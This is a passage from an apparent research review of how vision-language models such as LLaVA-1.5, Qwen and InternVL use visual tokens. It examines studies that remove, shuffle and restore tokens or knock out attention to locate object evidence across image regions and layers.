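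Random removal gives better evidence. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed 48% of all the tokens at random, which on average included about half of the object's tokens. Naming accuracy fell by only 3.3 points in the 7B model, 4.0 in the 13B model and 1.6 in InternVL. The models could therefore name the object nearly as well from a random half of its tokens as from all of them. Performance on the box task fell more, by 9.7 to 13.6 points.

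InternVL has a further kind of redundancy because it encodes a shrunken copy of the whole image as well as detailed tiles. Removing the object from the shrunken copy alone lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and removing it from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Removing it from both lowered accuracy by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate losses. For naming, we'd expect this result if either view usually contains enough information to recognise the object, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as complementary rather than redundant.

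Redundancy may also explain why the gradient ranking did so poorly, since a token with many near-copies can get a low score on its own even when the group is essential. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, removing the 48% of tokens with the highest gradients left naming accuracy at 32.3%, whereas removing the object's tokens, 8% of the total, left it at 19.4%.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the tokens, which keeps every vector but changes its place in the sequence. Shuffling all the visual tokens left LLaVA-1.5 almost unable to draw boxes. In the 7B model, box-drawing accuracy fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, but naming accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. The language model apparently needs an object's vectors, but not their arrangement, to name the object.

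Shuffling only the tokens within the object barely affected LLaVA's boxes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues concluded that these models treat an object as a container, meaning that its box depends on where the object-related tokens are and hardly at all on how the parts are arranged. When they tested this by copying random object tokens into the surrounding ring, the predicted boxes grew to match. But shuffling the tokens within the object reduced InternVL's box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%, so arrangement does matter in that model.

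### What the neighbouring tokens keep

All three studies removed tokens after the encoder, when attention may already have copied information about the object to other tokens. Overwriting only the object's tokens wouldn't remove those copies.

To build their dataset, Neo and colleagues covered the object in each photograph with noise before the image reached the encoder, and kept only the images where the model then failed to identify the object. Hiding the pixels therefore caused a failure on every image in the dataset, but removing the object's tokens after the encoder caused LLaVA-1.5 to miss the object in only a third of its descriptions. The most likely explanation is that the encoder had already copied enough information about the object into other tokens for the model to recognise it in the remaining cases.

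The comparison isn't exact, because a block of noise could mislead the model as well as hide the object. Neo and colleagues also don't specify which question they used to choose the images, and some images may have been selected only because the model happened to fail with one particular noise pattern.

Much of the missing information seems to lie close to the object. Also removing the adjacent tokens raised the share of descriptions that were undone from 33% to 72%. In the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, it lowered naming accuracy by a further 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. Slightly inaccurate outlines probably don't explain this drop, because the researchers had already counted as part of the object every token that overlapped its mask by even one pixel, and had corrected many of COCO's annotations.

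However, the neighbouring tokens could also matter because of what they themselves show. A plate under a slice of pizza and a hand around a tennis racket are both good clues to the object next to them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues made a copy of each photograph with the object painted out, which they could use to separate the two explanations. They could remove the object's tokens from the clean run and replace the adjacent ones with tokens from the painted-out copy. These would still show the plate but could contain nothing about the pizza. If naming accuracy then fell as far as it did when they overwrote the adjacent tokens with averages, the loss would come from information that had spread from the object.

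Under either explanation, the evidence is concentrated in and around the object, since removing tokens elsewhere does far less damage.

### Left or right without the target

A question about a relation involves two objects, whereas naming or locating an object involves only one. If the question is whether a mug is to the left or right of a chair, the mug is the target and the chair is the reference object. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the tokens of one of the two objects and tested whether the model could still locate that object and state the relation.

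The experiment used 614 photographs from What's Up, a benchmark with controlled arrangements of objects. In 206 of them, an object stands to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. The other 408 show two household objects, one to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. The model chose from four relations, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table lists the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent.

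| Tokens removed | Target located | Reference located | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and adjacent tokens | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and adjacent tokens | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |

Without the target's tokens, Qwen could rarely draw an accurate box around the target, but it still got nearly every relation right. Removing the same number of random tokens left relation accuracy at 95.4%, so the target's tokens mattered little more than others. Widening the mask by one token lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 for removing the same number of random tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the rough layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries. The poor box results are compatible with this, since a box in the right place but of the wrong size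 counts as a failure.

The LLaVA-1.5 results add little because both models did poorly on relations before any tokens were removed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 7B model started at 24.8%, which is no better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The 13B model started at 40.2%, which leaves much less room to detect a loss than Qwen's 96.1%. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) shows how a chance-level score can arise. On synthetic scenes, LLaVA-1.5 got 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and it scored 0% when the test required it to change its answer after the two objects swapped places.

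Qwen might work out the answer from the reference object, but the furniture photographs rule this out for left and right. If one of two household objects is clearly on the left, the other is probably on the right, so the model can answer without any information about the target. In the furniture photographs, however, the reference object is central, according to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) adds that the photographs form matched pairs in which only the target moves. With no trace of the target, a model would have to give the same answer to both photographs in a pair, so it could get at most half of them right.

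Liu and colleagues don't report results separately for the two kinds of photographs, but we can calculate a minimum accuracy for the furniture photographs. Of the 21 percentages for Qwen without removal and with removal of object tokens, 20 match a whole number of correct answers out of 614. The 94.8% after removing the target's tokens would then be 582 correct answers. Even if Qwen answered all 408 household photographs correctly, it must also have answered at least 174 of the 206 furniture photographs correctly, or 84%. After removing the adjacent tokens too, the minimum is 69%. Both minimums are well above 50%, so information about the target's side must have survived outside its own tokens and the position of the reference object.

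The background is one likely place for the remaining information. Cui and colleagues tested five models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier relative of Qwen2.5-VL. They placed three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They then swapped visual tokens between left and right, taking the replacements from a second image so that the colours stayed the same and only the information about order changed. Swapping the tokens of the squares alone didn't reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the answer switched to the colour on the opposite side.

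The result also held for What's Up photographs that Cui and colleagues had merged in pairs to show three objects. If Qwen2.5-VL works in a similar way, the background near the target would still indicate which side the target was on after its tokens were removed. Removing one extra ring of tokens would eliminate only part of that information, which fits the modest loss of 6.4 points.

The removal may also leave a clue, because it puts a block of identical average tokens where the target used to be. The language model might detect this block and treat it as the missing object. With only two objects in the picture, it would not need to recognise the target to answer correctly. A shadow outside the mask could also reveal the target's position. Liu and colleagues could test whether the block helps by adding a second one of the same size on the opposite side of the reference object. If accuracy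 then dropped, the first block had probably helped.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with the first. They used attention knockout to stop all positions after the image from attending to the object tokens. When they did this in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 13B's relation accuracy fell towards chance. Qwen's also fell, and by more than when they blocked the same number of random tokens. They conclude that relation answers depend on information from the object tokens, even though replacing those tokens at the input had barely affected Qwen.

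Unlike attention knockout, replacing the target's tokens at the input still lets the question tokens get information from the target's positions. Each visual token attends to earlier ones in every layer, so those positions may collect information that had spread to the background.

The experiments may also have covered different objects. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of the target or the reference but not both, and they describe the tokens in the knockout only as "object-aligned". If the knockout covered both objects, the model lost direct access to both at once, so a larger drop would be unsurprising. Replacing both objects' tokens at the input would make the comparison fairer.

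### Images that the filters exclude

The removal studies also tried to exclude cases in which a model guesses the object from its surroundings. Neo et al. hid the object with noise, while Schaumlöffel et al. and Liu et al. painted it out with LaMa, a program that fills a gap with plausible background. All three studies report keeping only images in which the model identified the object in the original but not in the altered version.

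This filter makes sense for finding where a model keeps information about an object it has actually seen. But like the filter in *V-SEAM*, it leaves images that can't be used to measure how often models rely on context. Suppose that 30 of every 100 correct answers would stay correct if the object were hidden. If removing the object's tokens made 72% of the other 70 wrong and none of those 30, the rate over all 100 answers would be only about 50%.

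The filter can exclude a large share of the data. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept 2,248 of 6,403 annotated objects, or 35%. We can't assume that context drove the answers for the other 65%, because an object had to pass the test for all three models. They dropped it if even one model failed to recognise it in the original photograph. If each model independently passed 70% of the objects, only 34% would pass for all three.

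Some of the remaining exclusions probably reflect how the models respond to questions. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the three models on photographs with the object painted out. Asked a yes-or-no question, the models wrongly said that the object was present in 56% to 70% of cases. Asked to list the objects in the same photographs, they wrongly included it in 27% to 45% of cases, so part of the higher rate must come from a tendency to answer "yes". The lower rate also has several causes, such as guesses from context, traces left by the painting and a tendency to list too many categories.

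It is also unclear which question Schaumlöffel and colleagues used for the filter. If it had been the listing question from their main experiment, every model should have named all 2,248 objects in the original photographs, but LLaVA-1.5 7B named only 58.1%. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee that context is useless for the listing question, so some of the 19% to 33% of objects that the models still named after the removal could be guesses from context.

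In the relation experiment, the filter tested whether the model could identify the target, so it wouldn't have excluded relation answers that the model inferred from the surroundings. The percentages for Qwen are also consistent with the full set of 614 photographs, so either every photograph passed the filter or Liu and colleagues applied it only in other experiments. They don't report relation accuracy on the painted-out photographs, which would show directly how much the model can infer when the encoder never receives the target.

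Researchers could measure the role of context by reporting the excluded images as a separate group. For each model, that group should contain only objects that the model names both in the original image and when they are painted out. Removing the object's tokens should have little effect on these images, and removing the surrounding tokens should have more.

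## Restoring groups of tokens and blocking attention

The removal studies replaced visual tokens at one point, just before they entered the language model. Researchers have also restored groups of tokens at successive layers, or blocked the attention that carries image information to text tokens, to find where the evidence for an answer lies at other depths. Their results vary so much with depth that we can't say which region of an image matters without specifying the layer.

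### Repairing answers to degraded photographs

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani and colleagues looked for the tokens that can repair a wrong answer. They degraded photographs by blurring or darkening them, adding noise, compressing them or lowering their resolution. They then restored clean image tokens in runs on the degraded photographs, using only questions that the degradation had caused the model to get wrong.

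They ranked the tokens by attribution patching, restored the top 1, 4, 16 and so on up to the full set, and interpolated to estimate how many tokens gave half the recovery of the full set. For comparison, they restored tokens in ten random orders. The table gives these numbers for four models on MMBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | Encoder, ranked | Encoder, random | After connector, ranked | After connector, random |
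|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 11.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 150.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |

In the encoder, half recovery took 12 to 23 tokens when they were restored in ranked order. Restoring them in random order took 4 times as many in Qwen3.5 and 15 times as many in InternVL3.5.

The evidence occupies fewer tokens after the connector in Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5, almost entirely because these models merge each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token. In Qwen2-VL, the 3.6 merged tokens cover 14.4 patches, compared with 12.2 before the merge. The evidence covers 14.0 patches after the merge and 13.4 before it in InternVL3.5, and 21.6 after and 22.6 before in Qwen3.5.

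These small numbers don't mean that a model normally relies on only a dozen tokens. Bhutani and colleagues had access to the clean photograph and chose the tokens for each question to push the model towards the right answer. They also scored each answer only as right or wrong, so a few clean tokens could look decisive when the model was already close to the right answer. Restoring about a fifth of the patch tokens in random order brought back half of the answers in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

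The results also cover only a minority of cases. Each model processed 149 images with five kinds of degradation, for 745 combinations. Restoring every token repaired the answer in 13.7% to 19.7% of them, depending on the model, and restoring the top 16 repaired it in 3.6% to 8.1%. In most of the other cases, the model answered correctly despite the degradation or incorrectly even from the clean image. Restoring more tokens sometimes reduced the number of repairs, so some clean tokens probably make the right answer less likely.

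In LLaVA-1.5, the small sets aren't explained by how much the degradation changed each token. Restoring tokens in order of that change took 199.2 tokens to reach half recovery, more than when choosing them at random. Register-like tokens don't explain the small sets either. After the connector, the 16 tokens with the highest attribution scores typically included only one to three of the 16 with the largest norms, compared with 0.4 to 1.5 expected by chance.

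A fifth model, Gemma 4 12B, has no vision encoder. A linear projection turns each patch into a token, which at that stage contains information only from that patch. Half recovery took 74.0 of the 280 tokens at the projection stage, even with the ranking, but only 22.2 in an early part of the language model. Attention in the language model's first layers may gather evidence into fewer tokens, as an encoder does in the other models, though Bhutani and colleagues note that results from one model can't establish this.

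Bhutani and colleagues don't establish whether the highest-ranked tokens lie in the target region. They mark the top 16 tokens on four blurred photographs, but caution that these examples are not evidence that the ranking consistently selects objects. They don't count how many tokens lie inside a box or mask. Some of their questions have no clear target, such as those about the emotion an image conveys or the relationship between people. GQA, which they used for other tests, would be more suitable because its questions come with boxes around the relevant objects. Researchers could rank the tokens for those questions and compare the share of top-ranked tokens inside the boxes with the share of the image that the boxes cover.

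### The repair limit

Bhutani and colleagues also restored all the image tokens at once, at one layer of the language model at a time. Let R(ℓ) be the share of wrong answers that this repairs at layer ℓ, and R(input) the share it repairs just before the first layer. They define

$$S(\ell) = \frac{R(\ell)}{R(\text{input})}$$

and call the depth at which S falls below 0.5 the repair limit. In a parallel test, they left the image tokens degraded and restored all the text tokens after the image, which comprise the question, the answer options and the prompt for an answer.

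At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 92% to 100% of the answers on MMBench, and restoring the text tokens repaired 1% to 3%. At the last layer, restoring the image tokens repaired 0% to 2%, and restoring the text tokens repaired 99% to 100%. By then, the text tokens already contained information from the degraded image, so restoring the image tokens rarely repaired the answer.

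The table lists the depths for seven models. The GQA figures come from a coarser selection of layers, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

| Model | Layers | Text tokens repair half from | Image tokens repair half until | Same limit on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
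| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Idefics3 8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 13.6 |

The repair limit on MMBench comes about 31% of the way through LLaVA-1.5's language model and 55% of the way through Gemma 4's. Layer 12, for example, is past the limit in LLaVA-1.5 but less than halfway to it in Gemma 4.

Within each model, blur, noise and low light gave similar limits. The largest spread was 1.44 layers on MMBench and 1.10 on GQA. Bhutani and colleagues adjusted the strength of each degradation to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so the result may not hold for much weaker or stronger degradation. All three degradations also affect the whole image. Different tokens may matter under each degradation even when the depth is stable, and in some models the correlations that Kumar S and colleagues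 measured between Γ and IoU varied with the corruption.

Image tokens stop affecting the answer at the limit, but they still contain information about it. At the deepest layer tested, restoring them repaired at most 1.2% of the answers in five models. Simple classifiers could still predict answers from the average image token at that layer, and their accuracy on degraded images was 79% to 89% of their accuracy on clean ones.

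Pasting in clean values is artificial, so Bhutani and colleagues repeated part of the test with Restormer, a program that cleans up noisy pictures without access to the original. Restormer's output corrected 56.5% of the errors in LLaVA-1.5 that clean tokens could repair. Inserting the tokens from its output at layer 8 corrected 39.1%, but inserting them at layer 12 corrected none. In Qwen2-VL, the rate was 68.7% at layer 10 and 9.0% at layer 18. The drop at later layers therefore doesn't depend on using tokens from the clean photograph.

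They also estimated the repair limit without degraded images. In a run on a clean photograph, they replaced the image tokens at one layer with those of a plain grey image and checked whether the answer stayed correct. They then used the depth at which half of the image-dependent answers stayed correct to predict the repair limit of a model left out of the fitting. The average error was 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 layers when they assumed the same relative depth for every model.

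To find the answers that depend on the image, Bhutani and colleagues subtracted those that survived when they inserted the grey tokens after the first layer. For Qwen3.5 on GQA, 81% survived. These questions offer two options, so we'd expect about 50% to survive through guessing. Qwen3.5 could apparently answer many of them from the wording alone, so no image token would matter much for those.

Bhutani and colleagues also tested 543 real photographs taken in poor light. They had no clean versions to restore from, so they used only the grey-image test. The answers stopped depending on the image tokens 2.3 to 2.6 layers earlier than with the clean benchmark photographs. The two sets of photographs also came with different questions, so the lighting may not be the cause.

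### Blocking attention

Attention knockout removes a path between tokens instead of changing the tokens themselves. A layer computes the attention weight α_ij, introduced earlier, from a raw score s_ij:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij} + m_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik} + m_{ik}}} .$$

The term m_ij is normally 0 if token i may attend to token j. Setting it to −∞ makes the attention weight 0. Because the weights must still add up to 1, a knockout also increases the weights on the other tokens that token i attends to.

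Bhutani and colleagues used this method to check the repair limit. In clean runs, they stopped the text tokens from attending to the image from a given layer onwards, and found the depth at which half of the image-dependent answers survived. This depth was layer 10.1 in LLaVA-1.5, almost exactly the repair limit. In Gemma 4 on MMBench, it was layer 22.3, about four layers before the limit, although the gap was not clear for every degradation.

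Gemma 4's knockout depth of 22.3 is very close to 22.0, the depth in the table of repair limits where restoring the text tokens begins to repair half of the answers. This may be because both tests depend on whether the text tokens already contain enough information to answer. Restoring image tokens can still work at later layers, because the text tokens there can still replace damaged information with clean information. In LLaVA-1.5, however, the knockout depth is closer to the limit for image tokens than to the one for text tokens, so this explanation fits that model less well.

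### General information first, then the object

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used knockout to compare patches that cover the relevant objects with patches that don't. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of GQA question, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and used only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

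In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question tokens to the whole image caused two separate drops in probability. The first averaged about 60% and occurred when the blocked layers were centred on layers 0 to 4. The second, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the question types but was smaller for questions that compare two objects or require logical reasoning about them.

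Zhang and colleagues then sorted the image patches by whether they overlap the boxes around the objects in the question. Blocking the patches outside the boxes accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and later specific information about the objects. The other three models showed a similar pattern, though in the early layers of the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, less information came from outside the boxes.

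The evidence is stronger for the later stage than for the earlier one. Blocking the patches outside the boxes could do more damage simply because it removes more tokens. If the objects cover a tenth of the image, for example, there are nine times as many patches outside the boxes as inside. The number of tokens can't explain the second drop, because there the smaller group had the larger effect. Comparing the outside patches with an equal number of patches on the objects would show how much of the first drop comes from their location.

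Blocking nine layers at once also makes it harder to locate the boundary between the stages. A block centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, and one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. Both include layers 6 to 8, so the results are better evidence for the order of the stages than for the exact layers where they occur.

It is less certain whether models need the early stage to answer correctly. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, restoring the image tokens still repaired at least half of the answers up to about layer 10, even though the text tokens had received only degraded information before that. The early information may therefore be something a blurred or noisy image can supply, such as the general type of scene. A 60% fall in probability also doesn't necessarily change the answer. If the right answer falls from 0.90 to 0.36, it is still the most likely unless another answer exceeds 0.36.

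### Describing an image through the query tokens

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs and blocked different paths from the image to the text. Another language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original. They scored the match by F1, which combines the share of the original objects that the new description kept with the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original.

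When the answer tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the average F1 was 0.4. The descriptions still named the most prominent objects, such as a black cat in a sink, but often left out details such as the toothpaste next to it. The answer tokens could get this information only from the query tokens, which are the text between the image and the answer. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that these tokens store a summary of the whole image.

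In the opposite test, the answer tokens could attend to the image but the query tokens could not. F1 fell to 0, but this may be because the knockout removed the information that there was an image to describe. In the examples Kaduri and colleagues show, the model apologised and said it couldn't describe images. It may still have had information about the objects, so the score of 0.4 is better evidence for the summary.

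Kaduri and colleagues also allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total. F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, depending on which text tokens they blocked in the other layers. Blocking attention very late should change little, but even that gave only about 0.8, mainly because the comparison of objects was ambiguous. Access in the middle layers was therefore enough to produce nearly the same list of objects. This is hard to reconcile with a large role for the early layers, but Zhang and colleagues used a different, much smaller model and measured the probability of a single answer.

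To find out where the missing details come from, Kaduri and colleagues looked at objects that the model named only when its answer tokens had direct access to the image. In the middle layers, attention from the words for these objects peaked within one token of the object in almost 73% of cases. This measures attention and not its effect, but the knockout had shown that the model needed direct access to the image to name these objects. Together, the two tests suggest that the model draws on the summary in the text for the main contents of a description and on local visual tokens for details.

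The image tokens and the summary in the query tokens also work better together than separately. Kaduri and colleagues kept the query tokens from the first request and the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, then asked new yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy was 61.0% with the query tokens alone, 62.4% with the image tokens alone, and 77.2% with both, compared with 84.8% for the full image. Using both gave a gain of 27.2 points over the 50% expected from guessing, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 23.4 points.

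### Which text tokens receive the image?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly different conclusion in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, image information went to the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn, and to the colon after it. Almost none went to the words of the question. When they allowed only three of these tokens to receive image information through the important attention heads, the model kept 97.7% of the normalised logit that those heads had produced.

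Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers group the tokens. Kaduri and colleagues divide the input into image, query and answer tokens, so the marker before the answer must count as part of the query. Zhang and colleagues give the model the question and "Assistant:" together, so their question group may include the marker too. The tasks also differ, since Kim and colleagues asked the same general question about every photograph in their experiment, whereas a GQA question names objects, and the tokens for those names may take information from the matching patches.

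The main aim of Kim and colleagues was to find the attention heads that transfer image information. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. Blocking one head had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They therefore blocked many different combinations of heads and fitted a linear model,

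$$\hat\pi(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b,$$

where x contains a 1 for each active head and a 0 for each blocked one, π̂ is the predicted logit of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and each number in θ estimates one head's contribution. The model explained at least 77% of the variation on average in all ten vision-language models. Most important heads were in the middle and later layers. In the LLaVA models, early heads gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little, which is further evidence against relying on attention weights.

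Kim and colleagues applied the same method to the LLaVA models, blocking combinations of visual tokens. Averaging over combinations makes this a better test than blocking tokens one at a time, though it can still understate the importance of tokens that have an effect only together. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but the model used only some of the object's tokens, along with a few from the background. This partly supports both sides of the dispute. However, Kim and colleagues illustrate the locations with example images and don't report what share of the contribution came from the background.

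The pattern of important heads barely changed when Kim and colleagues reworded the question in nine ways. The average similarity between the patterns was at least 0.91, where 1 means proportional. But these prompts all asked for the same thing. Bhutani and colleagues cite *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* among the evidence that the path from image to answer varies with the model, task and prompt. So a map of the tokens that influence object naming may not apply to questions about colour, number or position, even in the same model.

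### Tracing the object's tokens as a group

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied the restoration method to tokens grouped by location. They asked LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was in each of 500 COCO images. They added Gaussian noise to the whole image and measured how much of the lost probability of "yes" returned when they restored one group of tokens at one layer. This recovery rate has the same formula as Γ.

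The visual tokens formed three groups: those on the object, those before it in the sequence and those after it. Four more groups covered parts of the text. Restoring the complete state of the visual tokens had its main effect in layers 0 to 10, while the last text token became most important from layer 18 onwards. In between, the attention step of the last token had a strong effect as it gathered information from the earlier tokens.

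This agrees well with the repair limit of about layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5, although Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and a continuous score. Wang and colleagues also found a shift from visual to question tokens in LLaVA-1.5 when they edited single objects. Three different corruptions and sets of questions therefore give a similar depth, so the shift is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

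Li and colleagues found that the last token's attention to the object's visual tokens rose sharply around layer 15, but in the same LLaVA model, Bhutani and colleagues could already no longer repair multiple-choice answers at layer 12 with tokens from Restormer's output. Some of the attention at layer 15 may have little effect on the answer, or yes-or-no questions may depend on visual tokens for longer than multiple-choice questions do. Running both tests on the same questions would distinguish between these explanations.

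Two problems limit the use of the three visual groups for comparing locations. The first is that visual tokens enter the language model row by row. A mug that covers 6 by 6 patches in LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid spans 126 tokens from its first to its last, but only 36 of them are on the mug. The other 90 lie to its left and right. Taken literally, the group definitions leave these tokens out because they come neither before nor after the object, though the removal studies found that neighbouring tokens often contain useful evidence. The second problem is that the groups vary in size. A mug near the bottom of the image has hundreds of earlier tokens and few later ones, so a larger recovery from the earlier group could be due to the number of tokens in it.

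Inside the language model, the earlier tokens can't attend to the object, so they serve as a control group. However, the vision encoder may already have copied information about the object into them.

Li and colleagues tested the importance of the middle layers by trying to reduce the number of objects that the model wrongly reported. They took the last token's outputs from the most influential layers and added them to its outputs in later ones. On the hardest set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. It was 78.5% when they used only the first ten layers and 80.4% when they used only the last ten. The gain on POPE was much smaller in Qwen2-VL, from 88.5% to 89.0%. These results support the finding that the middle layers are important, but they don't show which parts of the image supplied the information.

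### Linking words to small regions

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, started from individual words of a caption and looked for the patches behind them. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate the MLP in one layer. It first converts the MLP's input x into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then calculates an approximate output:

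$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat y = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

In this study, each layer of Gemma 3-4B had a transcoder with 40,960 features, of which 64 could be active for any token. Because so few are active, researchers can trace a chain of features from an image patch to a word.

Damianos and colleagues multiplied the strength of each feature by an estimate of its effect on the word's logit, then summed the results for each patch. In their examples, nouns and adjectives depended mainly on small regions that matched their meaning. Removing the ten highest-ranked patches also lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten chosen by a comparable method, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the MLP's output without imitating how the MLP computes it.

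As a check, they paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-ranked patches then had almost no effect, and the traced chains contained few connections to the image. This shows that the method does not simply find an influential region in any photograph, whatever the question.

The study fits the removal results better than it fits a dominant role for the background, but it covers only one small model and a few examples. Damianos and colleagues judged from the images how well words matched regions, and did not measure the share of influence inside a box or mask. The estimates also use gradients, so they can miss patches that matter only in combination. Only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for a single word, and most were active for more than 20, so the features do not correspond neatly to concepts.

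### A different map at each layer

When LLaVA-1.5 answers a question about a mug, which visual tokens have the most influence depends on the layer at which the intervention is made. At the input to the language model, removing the mug's tokens and their neighbours does the most damage. In the first layers, the question tokens may receive more information from the rest of the image than from the mug. Around layer 10, the mug's patches become more important to them. A few layers later, restoring every visual token has almost no effect, so the map no longer shows an influential region, although the answer still depends on the image.

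Including the layers after the repair limit can lower the average correlation between Γ and IoU. Suppose one token on the target is influential up to layer 10, and no visual token is influential in the remaining 22 layers. With 576 tokens and a target that covers 8% of the image, the correlation is 0.14 in each of the first ten layers and averages about 0 in the others, where Γ contains only noise. The average over all 32 layers is then about 0.04, even though all the influence lies on the target. Kumar S and colleagues reported 0.051 and 0.046 for LLaVA-1.5. If they restored tokens inside the language model and averaged over its layers, the late layers alone could have reduced the correlation by about two thirds.

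Damianos and colleagues added up the contributions from all layers to make their patch maps, which avoids this problem because layers with no influence add little to the total. But the sum doesn't show whether a patch supplies general information early or the object's colour later. A separate map for each layer would show the difference. Researchers should also restore all the visual tokens together at each layer, because the location of the highest-ranked token means little at layers where restoring the full set recovers almost nothing.

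## What tokens outside the target contain

A token outside the target region can affect an answer for several reasons. Its patch may show something useful, such as the saucer under a mug, or attention in the encoder may have copied information about the mug into the token. The token may also have a role that has little to do with its patch. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by reading the tokens' contents and measuring their norms and the attention they receive. These methods can suggest why a token has a high Γ, but they usually don't show whether the model uses what the researchers found.

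### How much patches mix in the encoder

Trained Vision Transformers mix patches unevenly. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) mapped how much each part of an image affects a single patch's vector. In ViT-B, the vector depended mainly on its own patch and only slightly on others. The influence spread further in a larger model.

Much of the mixing may happen in the last layer. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) inserted the class token of an image classifier only in the 12th and last layer. Individual patch tokens then gave the right category for 75.75% of the images on average, and the best patch position reached 80.16%. Patch tokens had stayed local in the earlier layers, so the paper concludes that the last layer spreads nearly the same information over all tokens. If CLIP behaves the same way, LLaVA-1.5 avoids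 this step because it takes its tokens from the second-to-last layer.

Other measurements suggest that mixing starts earlier. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) grouped encoder tokens with similar vectors and checked whether each group came from one part of the picture. The groups matched parts of the picture best near layer 7, and the match steadily worsened after that. Beyond layer 12, the vectors also varied along far fewer dimensions, so tokens from different places were more alike.

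*From Edges to Depth* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 12-layer classifier. Object boundaries were easiest to read from the tokens in layers 5 and 6, and depth in layer 8, but both largely disappeared in layer 12. The paper also altered the depth information. In the middle layers, 76% of the change remained one layer later, while in the early layers less than 5% remained after two layers. Later layers apparently recompute some of what a token contains, so a clean token restored early in a corrupted run may lose its effect as its contents are recomputed from corrupted neighbours.

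How an encoder produces its output also affects the mixing. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), classifiers trained on individual patch tokens did very poorly when the model used a class token. When the model averaged all its tokens instead, the tokens became largely interchangeable in the later layers. The original SigLIP encoders have no class token, so their patches may not mix as CLIP's do.

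### Background patches that match the object's name

In CLIP, background patches often match the name of an object better than the object's own patches do. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, treated each patch token as if it were the class token and compared it with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". They took the tokens from the second-to-last layer, as LLaVA-1.5 does. In CLIP-L/14, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background patches in only 4.3% of images. The share was 2.0% to 2.3% in two smaller versions of CLIP, and 22.5% in a SigLIP model that they trained with a class token.

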